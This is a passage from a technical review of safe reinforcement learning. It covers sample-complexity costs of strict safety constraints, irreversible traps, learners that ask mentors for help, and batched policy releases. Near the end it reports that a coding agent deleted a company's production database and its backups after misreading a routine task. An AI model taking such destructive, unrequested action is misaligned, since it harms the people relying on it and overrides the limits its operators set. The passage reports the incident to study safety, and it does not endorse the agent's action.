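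Newer methods may make repeated slowdowns more likely, because they tighten the limits when conditions change. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, argues that fixed limits can become obsolete and that a system may have too little time to adapt to new ones. His method, LILAC+, divides the remaining safety budget by the number of steps left, then reduces the result if it predicts high risk or a change faster than the system can handle. For example, a system with a budget of 10 for its next 100 steps may use 0.1 per step. With typical settings, a predicted change twice as fast as the system can handle might halve this to 0.05.

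In a simulated motorway-merging task, LILAC+ had fewer violations than learners with fixed limits or none, and its reward was competitive. Tightening the limits when a system's knowledge is out of date makes sense because that is when it is most likely to make mistakes, but it is also when the system most needs new data. If the tighter limits slow its relearning, it may stay out of date for longer and so need them for longer. The merging experiments don't test for this effect.

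Tomashevskiy's *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a related method, which estimates how large a change the system has safely recovered from and intervenes if it predicts a larger one. In the same driving simulator, the method mainly reduced violations in short windows just after a change. But the traffic pattern had a one in two chance of changing at every step, so each pattern lasted two steps on average, which is too short for any learner to relearn its policy. The experiment therefore tests how well the system protects itself during changes, and can't show whether that protection delays relearning.

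### How to detect a recurring price

A direct test would use two copies of the same learner and make only one obey the constraint while learning. Both would face the same series of changes in conditions, with enough time between changes for each copy to settle. At regular intervals, the experimenter would pause learning and test both policies under the same safety limit. The experimenter would then calculate the difference in the two copies' cumulative regret, measured against the best permitted policy for the current conditions.

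Both copies have to relearn after a change, so taking the difference between their total losses removes the loss caused by the change itself. If the constraint causes a loss only once, the difference should rise at first and then stay level through later changes. If the loss recurs, the difference should rise again after each change. For Zonlex, a one-time loss of 1,440 from the floor would become 14,400 if the same loss occurred in each of ten periods.

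Repeating the test with different allowances would show whether the constraint causes the rises, because if it does, a smaller allowance should make each rise larger. Some of the changes should return the learner to conditions it has met before. If the rises get smaller on repeat visits, the learner has kept something useful, and the slowdown may shrink as it gains experience. For revenue floors, it would also help to compare learners that keep their savings with learners whose budget resets to zero after each change.

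A company usually can't run an unconstrained copy of its system on customers for comparison, but it can log how often the system falls back on the baseline. If that rate falls towards zero and stays there while demand changes, the floor has probably stopped slowing the system's learning. If the rate jumps after every change, the floor is probably slowing learning again each time, although the company would need the unconstrained copy to measure by how much.

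## Whether small violations are allowed

Suppose the delivery robot with the 10% damage limit causes damage on 10.2% of its runs after months of learning. Some operators would accept that, and others would have to withdraw the robot. In theory, whether a limit on average damage slows learning at all can depend solely on whether such small violations are allowed.

Theorists call the standard that allows small violations relaxed feasibility. The learner must return a policy whose expected reward is within ε of that of the best policy that obeys the cost limit, and whose expected cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. Under strict feasibility, the reward may still fall short by ε, but the expected cost may not exceed the limit at all.

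### The two bounds

Liu, Li and Yang worked out how many episodes each standard takes in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*. Their learner faces tasks of H steps with S states and A actions, and each step brings a reward and a cost between 0 and 1. The learner has to learn online, so it gets data only by running whole episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it needs at most

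SAH³/ε²

episodes under relaxed feasibility and

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)

episodes under strict feasibility. Here ζ is the safety margin (the Δ of the SWEET bounds).

The relaxed bound is of the same order as the number of episodes that learners need in the worst case without a constraint. So if small violations are acceptable, constraints do little to slow learning in this kind of problem.

Strict feasibility multiplies the bound by H²/ζ². With a horizon of H = 10, this factor is 1 at a margin of ζ = 10, 100 at a margin of 1 and 10,000 at a margin of 0.1. If learning took one day under the relaxed standard, it would take more than three months at a margin of 1 and about 27 years at a margin of 0.1. A margin of 10 is only a limiting case, because it requires a cost limit of 10, which no ten-step episode can exceed. Strict feasibility therefore leaves the bound unchanged only when the constraint has no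 effect.

The factor depends on the ratio of the margin to the highest possible cost. A margin of 1 is wide if the highest possible cost of an episode is 2 and thin if it is 1,000. Zuo and Stradi therefore divide margins by episode length when they compare their bounds with those for bandits.

### Why a thin margin is expensive

A learner can only estimate where its policies fall relative to the safety limit. Under relaxed feasibility, Liu, Li and Yang let it aim for a limit ε/2 looser than the real one, and the permitted violation covers its errors. Under strict feasibility, it has to aim far enough below the real limit to cover any error.

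Aiming below the limit reduces reward. If the learner tightens the limit by t, it can meet the new limit by running the safest policy in a fraction t/ζ of episodes and the best policy in the rest. The safest policy is ζ below the original limit, so the mixture is at least t below it. Reward per episode is at most H, so the learner loses at most tH/ζ. This loss stays within ε/2 if t is at most ζε/(2H), the amount Liu, Li and Yang use.

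If H is 10, ε is 0.5 and ζ is 1, the learner can tighten the limit by only 0.025, so it has to estimate costs to about that accuracy. Under relaxed feasibility, an accuracy of about 0.25 is enough. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so ten times the accuracy takes 100 times as many episodes, a factor of H²/ζ².

An operator can avoid the extra episodes by accepting a worse policy. In the same example, the learner could tighten the limit by 0.25 and stop once its estimates are accurate to 0.25. It would still meet the real limit, but the tightening could reduce its reward by up to 2.5 units out of a possible 10. Strictness can therefore either slow learning or lower final performance, and the operator has some choice between them.

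### Can a better algorithm avoid the cost?

Ni and Kamgarpour's lower bound showed that no algorithm can avoid the 1/ζ² factor in the worst case. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, had already proved this for learners with a simulator. They study tasks that never end, with later rewards discounted by a factor of γ per step, so 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. Relaxed feasibility takes at most about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) tests, whereas strict feasibility takes at least on the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²). Liu, Li and Yang point out that the lower bound also covers online learners, because a simulator can reproduce anything an online learner does.

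Vaswani and colleagues explain the reason with two options. Suppose a robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 and has a cost 1 above the limit, or a slow route, which earns nothing and has a cost 1 below the limit. The margin is 1, and the best policy takes each route half the time and earns 5. If the robot overestimates the cost of the slow route by 0.1, it has to take that route about 53% of the time to be sure of meeting the limit, and it earns about 4.7.

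If the routes are only 0.1 above and below the limit, the same error is far worse because it makes the slow route seem to be exactly at the limit. The robot then has to take that route every time and earns nothing. A robot that may exceed the limit by 0.05 could keep taking each route half the time, because an error of 0.1 in one route's estimate changes the average by only 0.05. In the formal proof, one of S × A nearly identical actions is slightly better than the rest, so the learner has to measure them all this precisely.

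Later work finds the same split in other settings. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) study systems that run indefinitely, with reward and cost measured as long-run averages per step. Requiring strict feasibility multiplies their bound by 1/ζ². This matches the earlier factor because the average cost per step is at most 1, so the margin ζ is already a share of the maximum. They also prove lower bounds with the factor 1/ζ², although one covers only learners that test every action equally often.

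Strict feasibility may require even more data when there are several constraints. In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025) obtain bounds that grow in proportion to the number of constraints, d, under relaxed feasibility and to d³ under strict feasibility. Five constraints would multiply the relaxed bound by 5 and the strict bound by 125, on top of the effect of the margin. These are upper bounds, and the growth may partly reflect the method of proof. An earlier relaxed bound that they cite grows only with the logarithm of d, though it grows faster with the number of states.

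When a system has too many states to count, as most deployed systems do, it's less clear that allowing small violations keeps constraints from slowing learning. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) gives a regret bound that doesn't depend on the number of states, but the bound contains a factor of one over the margin, even though the learner may break the limit during training. The paper has no matching lower bound, so a better algorithm might remove this factor.

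### What the guarantee leaves out

These sample complexity bounds apply to the policy that the learner finally returns, which is usually a mixture. Liu, Li and Yang's learner returns all the policies it has run, and the operator draws one at random for each episode. If half of them cause damage in 5% of episodes and half in 15%, the mixture strictly meets a limit of 10%. In Wei, Li and Yang's setting, the system draws one policy at the start and follows it forever. A large fleet could then meet the limit on average while some of its robots exceeded it for as long as they operated.

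The guarantees for the learning period are weaker. Liu, Li and Yang limit only the total violation, and they let cautious episodes cancel out dangerous ones. A learner that is 0.5 below the limit in one episode and 0.5 above it in the next has a total violation of zero.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) counts every excess in full. Its learner starts with a much tighter limit than required and loosens it as its estimates improve. The total excess hardly grows in the long run, but the learner gains reward slowly. Its regret bound over T episodes is of order T^(5/6). For a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

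A learner that must obey the limit in every episode needs to know more at the start. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, set out three cases for learners that balance several goals, such as speed and energy use:

- If the learner knows a policy that is strictly below the limit, and knows what that policy costs, every policy it runs can obey the limit with high probability, as in SWEET.
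- If it knows the policy but not the cost, it can run the policy, estimate the cost cautiously and still obey the limit throughout.
- If it knows neither, it has to search for a safe policy and may break the limit while it searches. The total violation stays below a constant, however long the learner then runs.

That constant can be large. Zuo and Stradi list a violation bound of order 1/ζ⁴ for an earlier algorithm that also starts without a safe policy. When the margin ζ is 0.1, 1/ζ⁴ is 10,000.

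Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm also needs ζ as an input, because ζ determines how far it tightens the limit. An operator with a simulator can estimate ζ first. Vaswani and colleagues show that about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) extra tests are enough to estimate ζ to within a factor of 2. If ε is small, that is far fewer tests than the learning takes. Without a simulator, the operator has to estimate ζ on the real system.

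### Average budgets and hard prohibitions

Relaxed feasibility suits limits where a small excess does little harm. Vaswani and colleagues mention wireless sensor networks, which have a limit on average power use. A sensor that uses 1% more power than planned needs a new battery slightly sooner. Many limits on money, computing time and minor damage are probably similar.

Other limits on averages have a sharp threshold, as when a contract imposes a penalty once the failure rate passes 2%. Strict feasibility fits these limits better. But if the operator can set an internal target of 1.8%, the learner may exceed that target slightly without breaking the contract. The operator then gives up some reward but doesn't need a very precise estimate.

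Some limits apply at every moment, so a machine that overheats at two o'clock has broken its limit even if it was cool at noon. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* covers this case by counting the excess at each step, so that staying under the limit at one step can't offset exceeding it at another. The learner doesn't need a known safe policy, but it may break the limit while exploring, and the paper bounds only the total excess. This would be acceptable if overheating only made the machine wear a little faster, but not if it could start a fire.

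Strict feasibility is weaker than a hard prohibition because it only requires the limit to hold on average. If the limit is zero, no policy can be below it, so ζ is zero and the strict bound is infinite.

How much a prohibition slows learning depends on whether the operator can list the forbidden actions in advance. A recommender that is forbidden to show certain films can remove them from its catalogue before it starts, so it has fewer actions to learn about and doesn't have to estimate whether each one breaks the rule. But nobody can list every steering movement that would lead to a collision, so a self-driving car needs a safety filter or some other source of knowledge about which actions are dangerous.

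### How to tell whether the margin is thin

The baseline policy provides the easiest evidence of how wide the margin is. If the baseline is well below the limit, the margin is at least as wide as that gap. A baseline close to the limit is weaker evidence, because an untried policy may be much safer. This is likely to matter when an operator sets the limit at "no worse than the current system", because the current system then has no margin by definition.

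To show that the margin is thin, the operator needs evidence about all policies, including untried ones. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm calculates the largest margin that any policy could have if every uncertainty in the data were resolved in that policy's favour. If this optimistic figure is small compared with the highest possible cost, the margin is almost certainly thin. Early in learning, the figure will be large whatever the true margin is, because the operator doesn't yet have enough data to rule out a large one.

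The reward gained by loosening the limit can also indicate that the margin ζ is thin. A result in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* implies that the best achievable reward rises by at most H/ζ for each unit by which the limit loosens. Suppose H is 10 and raising the limit by 0.01 lets the best policy earn 0.5 more. That is 50 per unit, so ζ can be at most 0.2. An operator could measure this gain in a simulator without breaking the real limit. A small gain doesn't show that the margin is wide, because even with a thin margin the limit may rule out little of value.

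The operator can also estimate how many trials it would take to measure the margin between the safest policy's damage rate and the limit. If the delivery robot's safest route causes damage on 5% of runs and the limit is 10%, about 76 runs are enough to estimate the damage rate to within five percentage points, with roughly 95% confidence. If the safest route causes damage on 9% of runs, the estimate has to be accurate to within one point, which takes about 3,300 runs. A team that has logged a year of runs and still can't tell whether its most cautious policy meets the limit should expect learning under strict feasibility to be slow.

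## Whether mistakes can be undone

The delivery robot can use 3,300 runs to measure its damage rate only if none of those runs destroys it. Most learning theory similarly assumes that later successes can make up for any mistake. Under that assumption, a learner can safely try everything and keep what works.

Suppose instead that a learner has 100 untested actions, each with a 1% chance of causing a permanent failure. If it tries them all, its chance of surviving is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Suppose also that its usual action earns 1 per step, one of the untested actions is harmless and earns 2, and the operator plans to run the system for a million steps. A learner that never experiments earns 1 million. One that tries all 100 actions earns about 2 million if it survives, but only about 740,000 on average. Exploring would almost double its earnings if someone could repair every failure, but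 when failures are permanent, it earns less on average than not exploring.

### How standard guarantees leave out permanent failure

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once entered, makes regret grow in proportion to time, whatever the learner does next. In its example, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. No algorithm can do well in both environments, because a learner that doesn't know which one it is in can only guess. Over a million steps, a wrong first guess loses about a million in reward.

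Theorists usually rule out irreparable mistakes by assumption. Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that bandit theory need only assume a lower limit on rewards, which limits the loss from any one bad choice. For Markov decision processes, theorists often assume that the system can get from any state to any other, or that someone resets it after every episode.

Another way to measure regret is to compare the learner only with what is still possible from its current state. By this measure, a robot that drives into a pit has no regret from then on, because no policy could do better from the bottom. Kosoy notes that algorithms with this kind of guarantee across general enough environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

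### An agent that has to try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved a general version of this. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected future reward gets arbitrarily close to the best still possible from its current situation. This requirement is weaker than low regret, since an agent stuck in a pit satisfies it.

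Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem also assumes that no course of action in the real environment keeps the agent close to the maximum reward forever. This assumption is called "No Heaven".

Suppose an agent presses a button ten times and then never again. In some environment that matches everything the agent has seen, an eleventh press would bring maximum reward forever. The agent would fall short of the best possible reward there, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to press an eleventh time, and the same argument applies to the twelfth press. The proof needs the No Heaven assumption because an agent that already gets almost the maximum reward loses almost nothing by leaving the button alone.

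The argument also works for longer courses of action, so the agent must try each of them infinitely often in any kind of situation that keeps recurring. If the agent could cause an event with probability at least ε whenever a certain recognisable opportunity arises, the chance that the event still hasn't happened after m attempts is at most (1 − ε)^m. If ε is 0.001, this chance is at most about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 attempts.

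With probability 1, therefore, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that opportunities for it to happen stop arising. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, at least for advanced agents in the real world. A chess program can play just as well without being able to destroy itself, but a robot that can't destroy itself probably can't do much else either.

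The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary adaptive systems will destroy themselves. It sets no deadline, so self-destruction could take far longer than any product's lifetime. It also covers only agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance, whereas an engineer who builds a delivery robot can rule out a world where driving into a canal brings endless reward.

An agent that maximizes expected reward, rather than guaranteeing eventual optimality, may sensibly stop exploring even if it can't rule anything out. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always earns 0.5. Another earns nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that this time never comes. Testing the second action early is worthwhile. But if the agent tests it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever earn anything falls to about 1%, and further tests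 give up more reward than they are likely to gain. The agent might then miss a permanent improvement. The theorem implies that a learner in a dangerous environment has to accept some risk of missing improvements, because an agent that is certain never to miss one can't stay both safe and capable.

### Asking a mentor

A learner that can't safely test an action can ask a mentor who already knows what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often it has to ask. In each round, the learner sees a situation described by n numbers and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period is the product of these probabilities for the actions taken in each round. Its regret is the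 mentor's chance minus its own.

The usual goal, regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, is too weak for catastrophes. If regret counted catastrophes, a bound of √T would allow about 1,000 of them in a million rounds. Plaut and colleagues instead want both total regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

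They assume local generalization, meaning that the learner can transfer what it learns between similar situations. If the learner copies what the mentor did in another situation, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

The first result is that if the learner asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, the learner's worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and asking about one section gives no information about the others.

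Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It can ask about at most a tenth of the sections, and in the rest it guesses wrong about half the time. A wrong action has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe on average, but the learner takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The mentor's rule in this proof has no pattern, because the safe action in each section is arbitrary. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result when the rule comes from a family that a learner could master by trial and error if mistakes were harmless. A family's VC dimension measures how hard it is to learn. It is the largest number of situations for which the family's rules can produce every possible combination of answers. "Brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" has VC dimension 1, since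 no rule of this form brakes for a distant obstacle but not for a nearer one. The theorem holds for families with finite VC dimension if situations aren't too concentrated in a few places. It holds without that condition if the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite.

The algorithm keeps a list of candidate rules, which all start with equal weight. In each round it does the following:

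1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.
2. It picks a candidate, usually at random in proportion to the weights, and looks at the action this candidate recommends.
3. It searches its record of unfamiliar situations for the most similar one in which the mentor took that same action.
4. If even that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and adds it to the record. Otherwise it takes the recommended action.

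The first two steps limit how often the learner departs from what the mentor would do. The last two limit the risk of each departure, because the learner acts alone only if the mentor took the same action in a similar situation.

Suppose one number describes each situation and the learner plans for a million rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it departs from the mentor's rule about 100 times, at a risk of about 1 in 10,000 each time, so the total added risk is about 1%. It asks for help in about 100,000 rounds (10%). If it plans for a billion rounds, the added risk falls to about 0.1%, and it asks for help in about 3% of rounds.

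### When actions change what happens next

The 2024 guarantee covers only the avoidance of catastrophe, which a learner might achieve without doing anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended it to learners that also have to earn reward, in Markov decision processes where the system may be unable to return to an earlier state. The learner and the mentor start from the same state and then act separately. If the learner falls into a trap that the mentor avoids, its regret includes everything the mentor earns afterward.

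The proof starts with a standard algorithm that needs the right answer in every round, and adapts it to learn only from randomly chosen rounds in which it queries the mentor. It then adds a rule that the algorithm also queries the mentor in unfamiliar situations, which keeps the total risk of catastrophe low. Finally, it shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this general way also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor.

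This last step splits the learner's regret into two parts. One comes from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same states, and the other from ending up in worse states. To limit the second part, the proof treats leaving the states the mentor would have reached as a kind of catastrophe. The earlier guarantee then applies, because it holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Over T steps, the regret is at most about T + 1 times the bound on the total risk.

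Both the regret and the number of questions are then at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), leaving out other factors, where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe each state. For a million steps, this is about 32,000 when n is 1, 530,000 when n is 10, and 930,000 when n is 100. A robot with cameras needs far more than a hundred numbers, so the bound doesn't rule out questions at almost every step.

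The learner also has to judge perfectly how similar two states are, which no current method can do. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the learner wouldn't have to ask about every kind of situation.

The mentor also limits what this learner can achieve, because the learner is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor. Kosoy's earlier algorithm can do better than its adviser if the adviser never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action in each state. When the learner plans about a million steps ahead, the number of questions is of order 32. But the algorithm needs a finite list of hypotheses about the world, and the bound grows quickly with the length of that list, becoming more than 1,000 times larger with 100 hypotheses.

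### Counting the price in requests for help

When some actions cause permanent failure, an unconstrained learner is no longer a sensible benchmark. In the example with 100 untested actions, it has a 63% chance of failing permanently and learning nothing more. A cautious learner that first asks a mentor about each action can earn almost 2 million, before any deduction for its 100 questions. It does better than a learner that never experiments as long as the deduction for each question is less than about 10,000.

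Caution doesn't necessarily slow learning when an agent can ask a mentor for help, but it does use up the mentor's time. Cohen and colleagues tested this with an agent called Mentee, which is more likely to ask for help when it expects to learn more from the answer. They ran it on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Other agents explored until they fell into traps, while Mentee scored higher than both those agents and its mentor. It asked for help on about 6.7% of steps. However, Mentee isn't guaranteed to be safe when it acts alone, and the result is an average of only 20 simulated runs.

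Helping a learning system takes less effort if a person can repair the damage afterwards. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots that could get stuck, for example by pushing an object off a table. A robot couldn't undo this by itself, but it could learn to recognise that it was stuck and ask a person to reset the scene. On the harder tasks, the robots needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, as few as a fifteenth of the number earlier methods needed. The method lets robots get stuck while exploring, so it doesn't help when the first mistake is fatal.

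Driverless cars show roughly how much staff time remote help takes. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its cars request advice from remote assistants when they need it. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is less than two minutes of staff time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. Nobody outside the companies can calculate how often the cars request help, though. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for this figure, and all seven refused to give it.

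The senator's office also describes a case in which the mentor was wrong. A Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. A learner that copied this mistake would have no regret by the measure Plaut and colleagues use. Asking for help therefore protects people only if the mentor is reliable.

If no mentor is available, a learner can sometimes do nothing. Liaw and Plaut study a learner that either runs its existing policy or abstains and earns zero. It knows that the policy works in familiar situations, and it tries the policy in slightly less familiar ones as long as the evidence doesn't show that this does harm. Its average regret per round then goes to zero. But abstaining gives no information about what would have happened, so if every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can achieve this. This approach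 also requires that doing nothing be safe. Some driverless cars pull over when they lose contact with their assistants, but a surgical robot can't always stop halfway through an operation.

### Are there many traps in practice?

One objection is that most deployed systems rarely make a mistake that cannot be undone. A recommender that shows a bad film can show a better one tomorrow, and a programmer can reverse most changes to code. If so, the earlier results on regret and safety margins apply, and constant requests for help would waste people's time.

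Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about a million actions by AI agents built on the company's Claude models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and these included usually harmless actions such as sending an email to a customer. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, although the models and the users' habits may both have changed in that time.

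The 0.8% figure probably excludes some traps. Claude itself classified each action separately, so the analysis couldn't detect a series of reversible steps that together did permanent damage. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a human in the loop, so the 0.8% describes agents working mostly under supervision. The rate might be higher for agents exploring freely.

Even very rare actions that end a deployment matter if the system acts often enough. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible and one in 10,000 of those ends the deployment, a system has only about a 45% chance of still being deployed after a million actions.

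Whether an action is a trap also depends on what surrounds the system. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company. Deleting a database is normally reversible because the company can restore a backup, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a single call to the cloud provider deleted the backups too. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent had misinterpreted a routine task, and the outage lasted 30 hours. That is less than a permanent failure, but a backup that the agent couldn't delete would have made the mistake much cheaper. (The agent wasn't experimenting, so a limit on exploration alone might not have prevented it.)

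Running many copies of a system can also let its operator recover from a mistake that would have ended learning for a single copy. A company with 1,000 delivery robots that loses one in a canal still has 999 to learn from, and has lost only the price of one robot. This doesn't work if all the robots receive the same faulty update at once, or if a robot injures someone.

The objection therefore seems right for most actions of most recommenders and coding tools, but not for all of them. That is a reason to require help for the few actions that nobody can undo and to let the system explore more freely elsewhere.

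### How to find out which case a system is in

The most direct evidence comes from testing whether people can undo the damage. An operator can delete a copy of the database, restore it from backup, and record how long this takes and what is missing. The operator should also check whether the system has permission to delete the backup. If an action passes these tests, the operator can measure the loss it would cause and treat it like any other.

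Xie and colleagues found a quick way to locate the first irreversible state in a sequence of actions. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a person can check the middle of the log, discard the half that cannot contain the first irreversible state, and repeat. About 15 checks are enough for a log of 30,000 steps, as long as the person can recognise an irreversible state.

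A clean safety record is weaker evidence of future safety than it seems. If a system has taken a million actions without a permanent failure, the operator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. At 3 in a million, the system would have a 95% chance of failing during its next million actions. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 5%, the operator would need a clean record of about 60 million actions. Even that record would not cover the new kinds of actions the system tries when it explores.

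How often the system asks for help can show whether caution is becoming less of a burden. If the mentor's rule is learnable and similar situations keep recurring, the system should ask less often. If it keeps asking at the same rate, it may be meeting new kinds of situations as fast as it learns about old ones, as in the negative result of Plaut and colleagues. A falling rate could also mean that the system has become overconfident. To check this, the operator can show the mentor a random sample of the actions the system was about to take without asking, and count how many would have done permanent damage.

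## How often the system may change its policy

Many operators test a whole policy and release it only if it passes, rather than having a mentor check one action at a time by answering the system's questions. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists recommenders, teaching software and medical treatment as cases where these tests take a long time, although collecting data with an approved policy takes little time or money. The system then has to learn in batches, because nothing it learns while running one policy can change its behaviour until the next release.

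### Four batches for a million rounds

In simple bandit problems, learning in batches adds little regret. In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) prove that about log log T batches are enough to keep regret over T rounds at order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. With logarithms to base 2, log log T is about 4.3 for a million rounds and 5.3 for a trillion.

The learner starts with every option. In each batch except the last, it tries the remaining options equally often, then drops any whose average reward is clearly below the best. In the last batch, it uses only the option with the best average so far.

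The batches have to grow quickly. If t_m is the round in which batch m ends, the schedule is

t_1 = a and t_m = a√t_(m−1),

with a chosen so that the last batch ends at round T. For four batches and a million rounds, a is about 1,585:

| Batch | Length in rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,585 | 1,585 |
| 2 | 61,511 | 63,096 |
| 3 | 335,011 | 398,107 |
| 4 | 601,893 | 1,000,000 |

Ignoring constants, any option the learner still uses after t rounds is probably at most about 1/√t worse than the best. A batch that ends at round t_m therefore loses at most about t_m/√t_(m−1), which this schedule keeps equal to a. Four equal batches would do much worse, losing 125,000 in the first batch alone with two options that earn 0 and 1.

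Ignoring constants and the number of options, the regret bound is 10,000 for two batches, about 2,700 for three and 1,585 for four, compared with 1,000 for continual updating. The cinema's method of running one trial and then committing is the two-batch case. Gao and colleagues also prove that choosing the update dates as the data come in can hardly improve on the best fixed schedule. In their simulations of 50,000 rounds with three options, about four batches came close to the regret of UCB with continual updates.

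If one option is clearly better than the others, a learner that updates after every round loses much less than √T, and a batched learner needs more batches to match it. According to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), it needs on the order of log T batches, and updating after every round instead would improve regret by at most a constant factor. *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) shows that batches of doubling length, twenty of which cover a million rounds, also preserve optimal regret when the best option depends on the visitor.

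Operators can't always choose when the policy changes, because a review board may meet irregularly. Qiao and Wu (2026), in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, find that the regret bound then depends on how long each batch is compared with all the rounds before it. The bound grows with the square root of the largest such ratio. If a learner has data on 1,000 visitors and must keep its next policy for 100,000, the ratio is 100 and the bound is ten times what it would be without batches. If no batch is much longer than everything before it, the bound is about the same as without batches.

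These results assume that average rewards stay the same. Qiao and Wu also study rewards that can change arbitrarily, for which regret is on the order of the square root of the sum of the squared batch lengths. Over a million rounds, this is 1,000 with continual updates, about 32,000 with a thousand equal batches, and about 690,000 with the four batches in the table. A company whose customers' tastes keep changing therefore can't rely on a few releases.

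An operator may still be able to let the system adapt a little between releases. In *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates*, Yu and Oh (2026) distinguish a learner that rarely retrains from one whose whole rule for choosing actions is frozen. Their learner uses new rewards only about log log T times over T rounds, but between those updates it tracks which kinds of options it has tried and directs its trials to the others. It achieves near-optimal regret with less computation than earlier methods that froze the rule. An operator who wants this flexibility has to test the rule for redirecting trials as well as the model.

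### Waiting until the data have doubled

A learner in a Markov decision process visits some states much more often than others, so its estimates improve at different speeds. A common rule is to change the policy only when the learner has doubled its data on some action in some state.

This rule loses little because the current policy is always based on at least half the data now available about each action the learner has already tried. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) uses this fact in its proof. Estimates based on half the data have errors only about 41% larger (a factor of √2) than estimates based on all of it.

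The learner also makes far fewer changes. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) bounds the number of updates under a version of this rule by SA log₂(8T/SA), for S states, A actions and T steps. With 100 states, 4 actions and a million steps, the bound is about 5,700 updates, or one every 175 steps on average. The learner in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* also waits for data to double and still achieves the near-optimal bounds described earlier.

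But 5,700 safety reviews would be far too many for most companies, and the rule doesn't let them schedule the reviews in advance. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) points out that such methods must monitor the data in real time to know when to change policy.

The waits also get longer as data accumulate. A learner that has tried a doubtful action 1,000 times in some state may have to try it 1,000 more times before it can stop. *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) shows that doubling keeps total regret low but makes the periods spent on a bad policy ever longer. The paper replaces doubling with a rule that requires a smaller and smaller percentage increase in the data before each policy change. This makes the bad periods much shorter and leaves the guarantees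 on total regret mostly intact. Without such a rule, a system that has run for years might give users poor results for months at a time.

### When each lesson depends on the one before

A bandit learner can test all its options in the first batch, but a learner in a task with many steps may be unable to test options at later steps until it has learned how to reach those steps.

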